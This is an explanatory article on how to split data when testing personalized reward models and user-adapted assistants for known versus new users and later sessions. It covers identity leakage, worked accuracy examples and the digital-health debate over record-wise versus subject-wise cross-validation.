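# How to test personalized reward models and assistants on new users and future sessions

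## Personalized reward models and the ways their test data are divided

A personalized reward model predicts which of two answers a particular person will prefer. A user-adapted assistant is a chatbot that changes its answers to suit the person using it. To test either one, developers hold back part of the data collected from people, train on the rest, and compare the model's predictions with the choices in the held-back part. Some ways of dividing the data put the same people in both parts and others don't, and the scores can differ even when the model and the data are the same.

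### What a reward model computes

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fitting a language model's output to what people want. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give an early and fairly simple example in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries of it and asked which summary was better. Then they took a language model that could already write summaries, added a layer that outputs a single number, called the reward, and trained it to give the preferred summary a higher reward. Finally, they used the reward to train the summary-writing model, because labelers can't judge every summary it produces during training.

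One such judgment is a record: a prompt x, two answers a and b, and which of them the person preferred. Most reward models link scores to choices through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Here r(x,a) is the model's score for answer a to prompt x, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. With equal scores the probability is 0.5. If a scores 1 higher it is about 0.73, and if a scores 3 higher it is about 0.95. Training makes the choices in the data as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log P over the records, so a confident mistake raises this average far more than a hesitant one. Testing usually relies on a cruder measure, accuracy, which is the share of test records in which the preferred answer has the higher score. Guessing gets 50%.

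Nothing in r(x,a) refers to the person. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, describe the usual practice as assuming that everyone has the same preferences and merging the labels, for instance by majority vote. But suppose Ana prefers the short answer to some prompt and Ben prefers the long one. A single scoring function will be wrong about one of them, whatever it does. The personalized form adds the user u as an input, r(x,y,u), where y is either answer, and the formula becomes:

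P(u prefers a to b) = sigmoid(r(x,a,u) − r(x,b,u))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so information about the user helps only if it changes that difference. If a model learned that Ana is a generous rater and raised all her scores by the same amount, its predictions would not change.

### How information about the user gets in

The most direct way to personalize a model is to put a user number in front of the prompt, so that the model learns during training what the number implies. A common refinement replaces the number with a learned vector, a list of values adjusted during training along with the rest of the model. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for an assistant. It built each user's vector as a weighted combination of vectors shared by all users, and placed it ahead of the prompt. The training loss has two parts, one computed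 with the user's own vector and one with a generic vector. At test time, a known user, meaning someone with records in the training data, gets their own vector. A new user gets the generic one, so the model isn't personalized for them at all.

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each user on that user's records alone. Given enough data, this should in theory fit each person best, but Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) argue in *PersonalLLM* that nobody can gather that much data from every user or store a copy of the model for each.

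Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, sit somewhere between these two. Their model learns B scoring functions that all users share, and each user has a weight for every function:

r(x,y,u) = w₁(u)·R₁(x,y) + … + w_B(u)·R_B(x,y)

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. One function might reward brevity and another warmth, but the functions are learned in training and may not correspond to anything a person could name. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the functions and fits only that person's weights, using the few labelled records the person supplies (the k adaptation records). Fitting a handful of weights takes much less data than fitting a whole model. Variational preference learning, one of the methods that Dong and colleagues compared, skips the fitting step and uses an encoder, a network that converts the user's records into a vector representing the user.

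The remaining methods change the text the model receives, not the model itself. For each new prompt, Dong and colleagues retrieved the three past records with the most similar prompts and added them to the input. In *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness across users, the input includes earlier questions, each followed by an answer the same user liked. A developer can also supply a written profile. For one version of their assistant, Kirk and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o condense a participant's demographics, self-described preferences and rated conversations into a short description. Another version received only the demographics. Because the fuller kind of profile summarizes records, a tester has to track which records went into it, just as with training data.

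A user's history here means whatever the model receives about that user at test time, whether past records, a profile or a learned vector.

### What an assistant adds

A reward model scores answers, while an assistant writes them. An assistant adapted to a user also retains something about that user from one conversation to the next. Zollo and colleagues begin with the problem that people have to explain their preferences to an ordinary chatbot again in every session. A session is a group of records that one person makes in one sitting or conversation. According to Kirk and colleagues, commercial products typically personalize by inserting text about the user into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

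An assistant is harder to test than a reward model, which can be checked against stored choices. The assistant writes new answers, and as Bose and colleagues point out, the people in a stored dataset aren't available to rate them. Testers either use another model in their place or go back to the people themselves. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from 52 countries two years after the original data collection. The participants talked with four models without knowing which was which. One of the four was trained on everyone's pooled preferences, with no user information.

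A developer needs this kind of comparison before paying for personalization. For reward models, it measures the personalization gain, which is the personalized model's accuracy minus that of a model trained without user information, on the same test records. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) notes that separately tuned models for millions or billions of users would need a great deal of storage and serving capacity. Putting user information in the prompt avoids that but makes every request longer. In *PRISM-X*, it took 38 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as the fine-tuned models did. The developer also has to keep personal data. If it measured the gain on people who were already in the training data, and most of its customers are new, it may be paying for an improvement that most customers never get.

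### Where the records come from

Few public datasets identify who made each choice and also hold many choices per person. PRISM is the best-known attempt to collect such data from real people talking about whatever they like. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. Participants filled in a survey, described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations: two on anything at all, two on something tied to their values and two on something controversial where they live. In the opening turn, up to four language models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The model with the highest-rated answer continued the conversation,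 giving two answers to rate at every later turn.

This gave 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. The number of records depends on how one pairs the answers, since four rated answers to one prompt make six possible pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, get about 57,900 pairs from PRISM. Each person contributed few of these pairs, and Dong and colleagues considered the dataset too small to model individual annotators well. The whole task took 70 minutes on average, so a participant's first and last conversations are probably close together in time.

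The Community Alignment dataset has more data per person than PRISM. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator contributed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, against 6 and 19 in PRISM. Annotators picked the best of four answers from a single model, which the researchers had prompted to reflect different values across the answers. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Some opening prompts went to many people, and 2,582 have at least ten annotators each. Researchers can therefore measure how much people disagree about the same prompt, but splitting the data by user can still put the same prompt in both the training and test sets.

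Reddit TL;DR is the summary data described above. Its users are the labelers whom Stiennon and colleagues hired through a freelancing site and two labeling firms. The researchers trained these labelers to agree with the researchers' own judgments of what makes a good summary, which makes the data an odd choice for studying personal taste. Its appeal is the large number of annotations per labeler. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers with at least 50 annotations and report an average of about 4,000 pairs each, while Dong and colleagues kept only the five most prolific. The published sizes don't match, so anyone using the data should count the records in their version. The original paper gives 64,832 comparisons, Dong and colleagues list 179,000 samples, and the figures from Bose and colleagues imply about 160,000 pairs.

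Other datasets use simulated users instead of people. PersonalLLM pairs 10,402 prompts with eight answers each, all from strong language models, and scores every answer with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights drawn at random, and the user's opinion of an answer is the weighted sum of the ten scores. Zollo and colleagues can therefore produce as many users as they like, each with as many records as the prompts allow. One setting controls how different the users are. At one extreme each user copies one of the ten reward models, and at the other the users nearly all agree. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that these users resemble people closely, and offer the dataset for developing methods. Unlike real people, simulated users also never contradict themselves.

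P-SOUPS, from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), is more schematic, with three dimensions that each have two opposing preferences: an answer for a schoolchild or a specialist, a brief or thorough answer, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. Combining one preference from each dimension gives eight personas. GPT-4 labelled the answers to 10,000 prompts, following one preference at a time. Dong and colleagues count six users rather than eight, presumably one for each preference.

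In synthetic data, the number of preference types matters as well as the number of users. One of the datasets in *PAFO* has 500 simulated users with 20 samples each, but only five types of preference. A tester can hold out 100 of those users and still have all their preference types in the training data.

LaMP is included here because its splits are unusually explicit, although it isn't strictly a preference dataset. Salemi and colleagues built its seven tasks from things people had written, tagged or rated for their own purposes: movie tags, Amazon reviews, news headlines, titles and citations of scientific papers, work emails and tweets. Each record pairs an input with the output a person produced for it, such as an article and the headline its author gave it. That person's other records form the profile.

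### Three ways to split the same data

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have one conversation a week with an assistant for four weeks. The numbers in the table are the weeks.

| User | Random within-user split | User-disjoint split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | train 1, 3, 4; test 2 | train 1, 2, 3, 4 | train 1, 2, 3; test 4 |
| Ben | train 2, 3; test 1, 4 | train 1, 2, 3, 4 | train 1, 2, 3; test 4 |
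| Chloe | train 1, 2, 4; test 3 | test 1, 2, 3, 4 | train 1, 2, 3; test 4 |

A random within-user split assigns records to training or test by chance, so the same people appear in both. In the table, the model also predicts Ben's first week from his second and third. The table understates the problem because it keeps conversations whole. Code that shuffles individual records can put one turn of a conversation in training and the next in the test.

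A user-disjoint split puts all of a person's records on one side. Chloe is a new user here, and none of her choices influenced training. If the method needs adaptation records, the tester might give it her first conversation and score it on the other three. Bose and colleagues did something similar with PRISM but also tested on known users. They randomly divided the participants with at least six conversations into 643 seen and 643 unseen users. They used half of each person's interactions for training or adaptation and the other half for testing, which gave separate scores for known and new users.

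In a time-ordered split, everything used for training or adaptation comes before everything used for testing. In the table, all three people are known users, but the model has to predict week 4 from weeks 1 to 3. Salemi and colleagues offer LaMP in a user-based and a time-based version. They describe the time-based version as ordering each user's own items. Unless the cut falls on the same date for everyone, this is a weaker condition, because one person's training records can be more recent than another person's test records.

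Not every dataset allows all three. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 queries, one per user, so one user's queries can't be divided between training and test. When there is a choice, researchers sometimes divide the data differently for different experiments in the same paper. To measure what reward models memorize, Verhoeven and colleagues kept each user's records together, so that nothing about a person's preferences would leak from training into the test. For their other experiments that needed held-out data, they split by preference pair.

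## Deciding which users and which moments a score must hold for

Which of these splits is right depends on how the score will be used. A random within-user split suits a research team filling gaps in a dataset where each annotator labelled only some of the prompts, but it misleads a company that is about to open its assistant to new users. So before dividing any data, the tester has to decide on the target of the evaluation, which is the people and the period that the score should describe.

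### Four targets

Four targets cover most uses. To write them as formulas, let c(r, h) be 1 if the model, given history h, scores the preferred answer in record r higher than the other, and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy is the expected value E[c], the average of c over all the people and records that the target covers. K is the set of known users, and P is the population that new users come from. For a user u, D(u) stands for the records u produces during the training period, D′(u) for those u produces later, and h(u) for the history from u's training records.

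- Known user, same period: E[c(r, h(u))], with u from K and r from D(u)
- Known user, later session: E[c(r, h(u))], with u from K and r from D′(u)
- New user with no records: E[c(r, ∅)], with u from P and r any record of u
- New user with k adaptation records: E[c(r, h)], with u from P, h made of k labelled records of u, and r any other record of u

The tested record r is never one of the records in the history.

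Few products match the same-period target, because a product predicts what people will choose after its training ends. Researchers who decode brain signals have a similar list of within-session, cross-session and cross-subject tests. *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (2024) describes within-session scores as an upper bound on what a method achieves in live use. The cross-session test in that benchmark leaves out one session at a time, so a model can be trained on a person's second session and tested on their first. A test for later sessions has to use only sessions that came before the one being predicted.

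Researchers who study recommender systems call testing on known users weak generalization and testing on new users strong generalization. In *Where Do We Go From Here?*, Schnabel (2022) criticizes the field for overwhelmingly testing weak generalization. In five public datasets of ratings and purchases, he found that at least one new user arrived on 93.5% to 100% of days, depending on the dataset.

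A new user with no labelled records may still have a history that the model can use. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants built profiles of memories from their own ChatGPT conversations, then compared answers that drew on those memories with answers that didn't. The data was split by participant, so the reward model had the test participants' memories but none of their labels. It predicted 72.8% of clear preferences correctly. That score applies to new users who bring a profile, and it may not hold for those who start without one. The ∅ in the formula means only that there are no labelled records, so a tester should also say what else the model receives.

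Published papers often report accuracy on "unseen" users, but the model may still have some data about them. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines unseen users in a footnote as those who are absent from training but provide a few preference examples at test time. On PRISM, the model received half of these users' conversations. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) likewise infers each unseen user's weights from a small reference set. Both papers measure accuracy for new users with k records, so their scores can't be used as estimates of accuracy for users with no records.

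The two papers also average differently. Cai and colleagues compute an accuracy for each user and then average over users, which matches the formulas above, where a person is drawn first and then a record. The other paper averages over all test records, so people with more records have more weight. If one heavy user has 100 test records and 80% accuracy, and four light users have 10 records each and 60% accuracy, the average over records is 74.3%. The average over people is 64%, and this is the figure a developer needs if they care about the typical customer.

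### A worked example

Suppose every record offers a short answer and a long one that are otherwise equally good. Half the users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and each user chooses their preferred length in 80% of pairs. The model has nine training pairs from each known user and always predicts the length that user chose more often. If Ana chose the short answer in at least five of her nine pairs, the model predicts short for her every time.

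The prediction is correct if the majority shows Ana's real taste and she follows it, or if the majority is misleading and she happens to go against her taste. With q as the probability that the majority shows her real taste,

accuracy = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

For nine pairs, q is the probability that at least five of them follow her taste:

q = Σ C(9, j) · 0.8^j · 0.2^(9−j), summed over j = 5, …, 9, = 0.9804

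Here C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j pairs out of nine. The accuracy for known users is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9804 = 0.7883, or 78.8%. Knowing everyone's taste for certain would give 80%, only 1.2 percentage points more than the model reaches with nine pairs.

For a new user with no records, the model can only guess, so q is 0.5 and accuracy is 50%. With three adaptation records, the model infers the person's taste correctly if at least two of them follow it, so q = 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 and accuracy is 73.8%. With nine records, the model predicts a new user's choices as accurately as a known user's.

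Suppose that by a later session, 10% of known users have reversed their taste since training. Their old records now predict the opposite of what they prefer, so accuracy is 0.2117 for them and 0.7883 for the other users. The average over everyone is 0.9 × 0.7883 + 0.1 × 0.2117 = 0.7306.

| Target | Records the model has from the person | Accuracy | Gain over a model without user information |
|---|---|---|---|
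| Known user, same period | 9 | 78.8% | 28.8 points |
| Known user, later session | 9, all old | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| New user | 0 | 50.0% | 0 points |
| New user | 3 | 73.8% | 23.8 points |
| New user | 9 | 78.8% | 28.8 points |

The last column assumes that the model without user information always gets 50%, because the population is evenly divided. In this example, three fresh records help slightly more than nine old ones. Most products serve a mix of these users. If 70% of next month's records come from known users and 30% from newcomers who have supplied nothing, the developer should expect about 66% accuracy.

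When Cai and colleagues tested their best model on PRISM, it scored 65.3% on seen users and 65.2% on unseen users. The model had received half of the conversations from both groups, so near-equal scores are expected from the example in the table and don't show that the model can work without records.

The 80% is invented, but it may be realistic. Someone who follows their taste in 80% of pairs, independently each time, would make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and favored the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. With so few people, the exact match is luck. Agreement was higher, at 73.9%, for pairs where the participant had first called one answer much better. Choices against someone's usual taste may also follow a pattern. A person who generally likes short answers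 may want a long one every time they ask for a recipe, and a better model could learn that.

There is less evidence about the 10% who reverse. *DRACULA* (2026) is a dataset of choices about what a research agent should do when it writes a report, such as adding a comparison table. Five months after the first round, 18 of its annotators chose again for four of their own queries. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a macro-F1 of 0.672, where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. Some of that disagreement must be the ordinary inconsistency that shows up within three days, but the annotators' explanations suggest real changes too. One had first wanted a report to begin with definitions because they suited the intended audience, and later rejected the idea because they already knew the definitions themselves. The annotator's purpose had changed, though arguably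 not their taste, and a model given only past choices can't detect that.

*DRACULA* also includes a test close to the later-session target. It sorted the queries by date and had the language model GPT-5 predict choices on the newest tenth. GPT-5 scored 0.614 when its prompt included examples from all users and 0.683 when it included only the same person's past choices. So a person's history can still help predict their choices in later queries, even though people's choices are unstable.

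### Averaging over people or holding one person fixed

Behind the four targets is a distinction that Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher who works with brain images, explains in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), a debate about how to test medical predictions. He starts from the quantity that repeated splitting tries to estimate:

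E over training sets [ E over new data (X, y) [ error(y, f(X)) ] ]

X is the model's input, y is the correct answer, and f is the model trained on a given training set. The inner average is over new data for one trained model, and the outer average is over the training sets the developer might have collected. In the worked example, once the model has Ana's nine pairs, its accuracy on her is either 80% or 20%, depending on whether those pairs reflect her real taste. The 78.8% is the average over all the sets of nine pairs she might have produced.

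Varoquaux then adds a variable Z for the person's identity. If the model will serve new people, he writes, the averages must be marginal with respect to Z, meaning they are taken over people as well as records. This requires a user-disjoint split. If the model will predict a person's future from their own past, the averages are conditional on Z, so the person stays fixed and their records belong in both the training and test sets. In the same debate, Saeb and colleagues add that a random split is still wrong in this second case, because it lets the model use data from the patient's future.

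A score for new users with k adaptation records combines a marginal and a conditional average. The tester draws people at random from outside the training data (the marginal part) and measures accuracy given k records from each of them (the conditional part). A user-disjoint split without adaptation covers only the marginal part, so it will underrate a product that begins by asking newcomers to compare a few answers.

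Statisticians handle the same problem with mixed-effects models, which combine a shared pattern with a deviation for each person, called a random effect. The package *NoLimits.jl* (2026) offers two forms of cross-validation for these models. One holds out some of each person's observations and uses the remaining ones to estimate that person's deviation. The other holds out whole people, which leaves no observations for estimating their deviations, so it uses the model's population-level estimates.

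Predicting for a person with the average deviation can give a different answer from averaging the predictions over everyone. Suppose a reward model uses the sigmoid formula, and for some prompt the score of answer a minus the score of answer b is 4 for 30% of people and −1 for the other 70%. The average difference is 0.5, so an average person would prefer a with probability 0.62. Averaged over people, the probability of preferring a is 0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.48, so b is the better prediction. A model that gives every newcomer an average user vector can therefore do worse than one that accounts for the variety of users.

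User information can still help people who haven't supplied any. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) deals with medical studies at several hospitals. A new hospital has no outcome data, so a model can't estimate how it differs from the others, but modelling the differences between the old hospitals can still give a more precise estimate of what they have in common. Similarly, a reward model trained on labels marked as Ana's or Ben's may learn a better general scoring function. Its gain for a newcomer with no records could then be above zero, even though it isn't adapting to that person.

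### When the use of identity counts as leakage

In machine learning, leakage means that a model benefits in testing from information it won't have in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, count dependence between training and test records as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. The extreme and common case is when the same people appear in both sets. Their example is a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images but tested on other images from patients in the training data.

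A personalized model is supposed to use identity. If Ana has preferred brief answers before, her assistant should answer briefly, and a test that hid her past choices wouldn't measure whether it can do this. Identity leakage occurs only when a score benefits from recognizing a person or their records in a way that won't be possible in the use the score is meant to predict. In the worked example, 78.8% is correct for known users whose tastes haven't changed, but it is 28.8 points too high as a forecast for newcomers with no records.

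Whether a split leaks therefore depends on the claim being tested as well as the split itself. A model may predict held-out choices of the 1,500 people in a dataset but fail to predict what users outside it prefer.

### How identity raises a score

Identity can help a model in several ways, and some of them last longer than others.

Stable taste is what developers want a model to learn. Ana likes short answers on any subject, so what the model learned from her tax questions also helps with her gardening questions. It keeps helping in later sessions until her taste changes. For a new user, the benefit starts with the first few adaptation records.

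Repeated topics are less dependable. If Ana often asks about her tomatoes, a model can learn which tomato answers she likes without learning her general taste, which helps only while she keeps asking about tomatoes. A random split tests her on the same mix of topics she asked about during the training period, so it can't show how the model does after she changes the subject. Other people's repetitions matter too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports high rates of duplicate and near-duplicate prompts, within and across months, on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different language models. Some repetition is therefore part of normal use and belongs in a realistic test, but it becomes leakage when the test contains more of it than the product will encounter.

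Splitting near-duplicate records from one conversation between training and test data is harder to justify. Someone may rephrase a question and choose between nearly the same two answers again, and a random split can put one choice in the training data and the other in the test data. Converting ratings into pairs, as researchers do with PRISM, causes a similar problem. If the training pairs show that a participant rated answer A above B and B above C, the participant's preference in the test pair of A and C follows from them.

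Suppose that a fifth of the test pairs in the worked example have such a twin in training, and that the model has memorized every twin's label. Accuracy on the random split is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7883 = 0.8306, or 83.1%. That exceeds the 80% that perfect knowledge of everyone's taste would give, and is 4.2 points above the true accuracy for known users. If the model has memorized only half of the twins' labels, the score is 80.9%.

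Perfect recall is the worst case. Sharma (2026) measured something similar in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, using simpler models on eight tabular datasets, two of them synthetic. Copying a random fifth of the test records, labels included, into the training data raised ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by 1.52 points on average. Random forests, which can single out very specific cases, gained 2.55 points, and logistic regression gained 0.65. These points aren't comparable with accuracy points, and a large language model can memorize more than either method. But because the gain differed between the two methods, there is no standard correction to subtract from a score.

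Holding out users doesn't always remove near-duplicates either. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 of the about one million ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. It removed near-duplicates as well as splitting the data by user.

The last way is through labelling habits, which are regularities in how someone fills in the form. For example, a tired annotator might pick whichever answer is on the left. A model that learns this habit will predict that annotator's held-out labels well, but the habit is useless for prediction when the assistant shows only one answer. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't learn this habit because it has no information about position, but a language model that reads both answers in order, along with the person's past choices, can.

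A check on the average annotator can miss such habits. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, human annotators showed no significant preference for either position. Some could still have favored the left position and others the right, and a personalized model could learn each person's habit even though the habits cancel out overall.

Habit is harder to separate from taste when it concerns a property of the answers. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives each annotator k a number θₖ that is added to the score of any answer with a chosen attribute, such as being long. The paper proves that, if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the votes determine the differences between these numbers but not their average. If everyone favors long answers, the votes can't show whether long answers are better or everyone is biased. The votes also can't show why one annotator's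 θₖ is larger than another's. That annotator may enjoy reading long answers, or may be in a hurry and think long answers look thorough. The first reason will still apply when that person uses the assistant, but the second may not.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up from cues in the question. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it won't average out. A test on held-out labels rewards a model for predicting these answers as much as for predicting real preferences. Splitting the data by user or date doesn't help, because the new labels are collected with the same kind of form.

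### Why the measured gain can be too small

All of these effects raise accuracy, but the personalization gain is the personalized model's accuracy minus the baseline's, and identity can raise the baseline too. In the worked example, a model without user information can also use the twins to recall pairs it has seen before. If it does so perfectly, it scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% instead of 50%. The personalized model scores 83.1%, so the leak raises both accuracies but reduces the measured gain to 23.1 points, from a true gain of 28.8 for known users.

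A baseline can also identify the user from the prompt, even after developers remove the user number, because people have recognizable ways of asking for things. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analyzed about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users, separating the content of each request from the wording that stays the same whatever the task. Users settled on their wording within a handful of sessions, and patterns from the earliest sessions came back 5 to 50 times more often than they otherwise would have.

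*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested whether prompts can identify who wrote them. The study took 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users and trained classifiers to name the user. Half of those prompts were under 100 characters. The best classifier was right 64.2% of the time, against about 0.1% by chance. A classifier using only ten simple measures of style, such as word length and the share of punctuation, was right 24.9% of the time.

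These figures probably overstate how much comes from style. WildChat identifies users by internet address, each user's prompts were in both training and test, and none of the filters that Patel and colleagues describe removes repeated templates. When they paraphrased the test prompts, accuracy fell to 42.9%. Recurring topics must account for a good deal of the accuracy, since 42.9% is still hundreds of times better than chance, though Patel and colleagues take the fall as proof that the fingerprint lies in the wording. The distinction hardly matters for a reward model, because either wording or topics can reveal who wrote a prompt and, in turn, what that person likes. But these results don't show that reward models make this connection, because Patel and colleagues trained their classifiers to identify people, and nobody trains a reward model for that.

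A baseline that recognizes users from their prompts could greatly reduce the measured gain from personalization. Suppose the model without user information in the worked example recognizes the writer of 60% of test prompts, applies what it learned about that person's preferences, and guesses on the rest. It scores 0.6 × 0.7883 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 67.3%, and the measured gain shrinks from 28.8 points to 11.5. For a developer with a fixed set of known users, 11.5 points is a fair estimate of what the user number adds, because the baseline would recognize the same people after deployment. The estimate is too low for new users who supply nine records each, because the baseline has no training data from them and drops to 50%, while the personalized model still scores 78.8%.

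Some of what a model learns from prompts does carry over to new users. If people who write tersely tend to like terse answers, a baseline can learn that from one group and apply it to another without recognizing anyone, and the resulting gain in its score on new users is legitimate. Whether a baseline can recognize users also depends on who wrote the prompts. PRISM's participants wrote their own, so a baseline could recognize them. The labelers of Reddit TL;DR judged summaries of other people's posts, and the writing in those posts gives no clue to who was judging.

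## What digital health learned from splitting by record and by subject

Digital health researchers use phones and wearable sensors to diagnose illness. A typical study takes many recordings from each of a few dozen people, some ill and some healthy, and trains a classifier to tell from a single recording whether that person is ill. These researchers call a random within-user split record-wise and a user-disjoint split subject-wise. Their argument about these splits began with *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017), which compares the two in a thought experiment, a real dataset, a simulation and a review of published work.

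### Recognizing the patient instead of the disease

The thought experiment has four people and one measurement, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. The patients are slower on average, but the faster patient walks faster than the slower healthy person, so a classifier tested on people who are not in its training data will get about half of them right. Now suppose that each person supplies ten records and the tester holds out one of the 40. If it comes from the healthy person who walks at 0.4, the training data still contains nine records at exactly 0.4, all labelled healthy. The same holds for the other three people, so the classifier scores 100% by matching each speed to a person it has already seen, even though it has learned almost nothing about Parkinson's.

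For real data, Saeb and colleagues used a public dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up or down stairs. Each of its 10,299 records summarizes 2.56 seconds of movement in 561 numbers, and the task is to identify the activity. Their classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They tested it by k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. They varied the number of people and the number of folds, and repeated each test 100 times.

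| People and folds | People in training, subject-wise | Error, subject-wise | Error, record-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people, 2 folds | 1 | 27% | about 2% |
| 30 people, 2 folds | 15 | 9% | about 2% |
| 30 people, 30 folds | 29 | about 7% | about 2% |

Most of the 25-point gap in the top row comes from training on a single person. The bottom row is a fairer comparison, and there the record-wise error is still less than a third of the subject-wise error. The explanation can't be quite the same as in the walking example, because everyone in this dataset performed all six activities, so knowing who made a record doesn't reveal its label. A random split could still help the classifier by showing it how the person being tested climbs stairs, or by giving it a record from a few seconds earlier. The average person's 343 records cover less than 15 minutes of movement.

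The simulation goes back to diagnosis, and separates what differs between people from what varies within a person. Each simulated person s has several records r, and each record has ten features n:

y(s,r,n) = a·β(s) + b·u(s,n) + c·v(s,r,n) + d·ε(n)

Here β(s) is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, so the first term is the effect of the disease. The term with u is a random number drawn for each person and feature, and it stays the same in all of that person's records. The term with v is noise drawn again for each record, and ε is a small shift that everyone shares. Saeb and colleagues fixed a at 0.5 and d at 0.1, gave each person 100 records, and varied b and c from 0 to 2.

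At one extreme, b is 2 and c is 0, so all of a person's records are identical and a classifier can pass a record-wise test by matching each test record to a training record. For a new person, the best possible classifier adds up the ten features and checks whether the total is high or low. It is right with probability Φ(0.5 × √10 / 2) = 0.785, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it would misdiagnose 21% of new people. At the other extreme, b is 0 and c is 2, so the features don't identify the person and the lowest possible error is 21% under either split.

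The random forests behaved similarly. With four people, raising b alone left the record-wise error low while the subject-wise error rose steeply. With 32 people, both errors rose because it is harder to tell 32 people apart than four, but the record-wise error stayed lower. Saeb and colleagues also tested every trained forest on ten more simulated people to find its true error. The subject-wise estimate was close to this true error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low.

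### How common the practice was

To find out how many researchers were splitting by record, Saeb and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers published since 2010 that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes. They screened the first 200 of 369 results and kept 62 papers that had several records per person, built models meant to work for new people, and described their testing clearly enough to classify. Of these, 28 split by record and 34 by subject. Among the 47 papers that reported usable accuracies, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13.0% for those that split by subject. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often.

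The 45% figure is good evidence that record-wise splitting was common, but the gap in median error is weaker evidence about its effect. The two groups of papers studied different conditions with different sensors and different numbers of people, and the record-wise papers may have had easier problems. Only a comparison of both splits on the same data, such as the one with 30 people carrying smartphones, isolates the effect of the split.

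Later reviews suggest that some fields avoid leakage better than others. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, found that only 17 of 63 papers applying deep learning to recordings of brain activity clearly kept training and test subjects separate. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) rated 85 of 91 brain-imaging studies at low risk of leakage, though those ratings rely on what each study reported about its own procedures.

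### Little's objection

Max Little, a mathematician who had reviewed the paper for the journal, thought that its advice could do harm. His argument in Little and colleagues, where Varoquaux also set out his marginal and conditional averages, goes roughly as follows:

1. The standard theory of cross-validation assumes that all records are independent of one another and come from the same distribution.
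2. Records can cluster by person and still meet both conditions. Imagine picking a person at random, drawing a value from that person's usual range, and repeating this many times. Each value depends on whose it is, but not on the other values.
3. If a tester splits such records at random, the training and test sets are independent and have the same distribution, so the record-wise estimate is valid.
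4. If the tester splits them by person, the two sets contain different people's ranges and have different distributions. The subject-wise estimate then breaks the assumption that it relies on.
5. A model trained without some people may never see part of the pattern that links the measurements to the disease. It will underfit, and its error will be high for that reason.

If this is right, the subject-wise error may be the misleading one. To support the argument, Little used voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease. For the feature he examined, each person's values had a different distribution from everyone else's. Yet the correlation between consecutive recordings from the same person averaged only 0.06, which he took to mean that the recordings were effectively independent.

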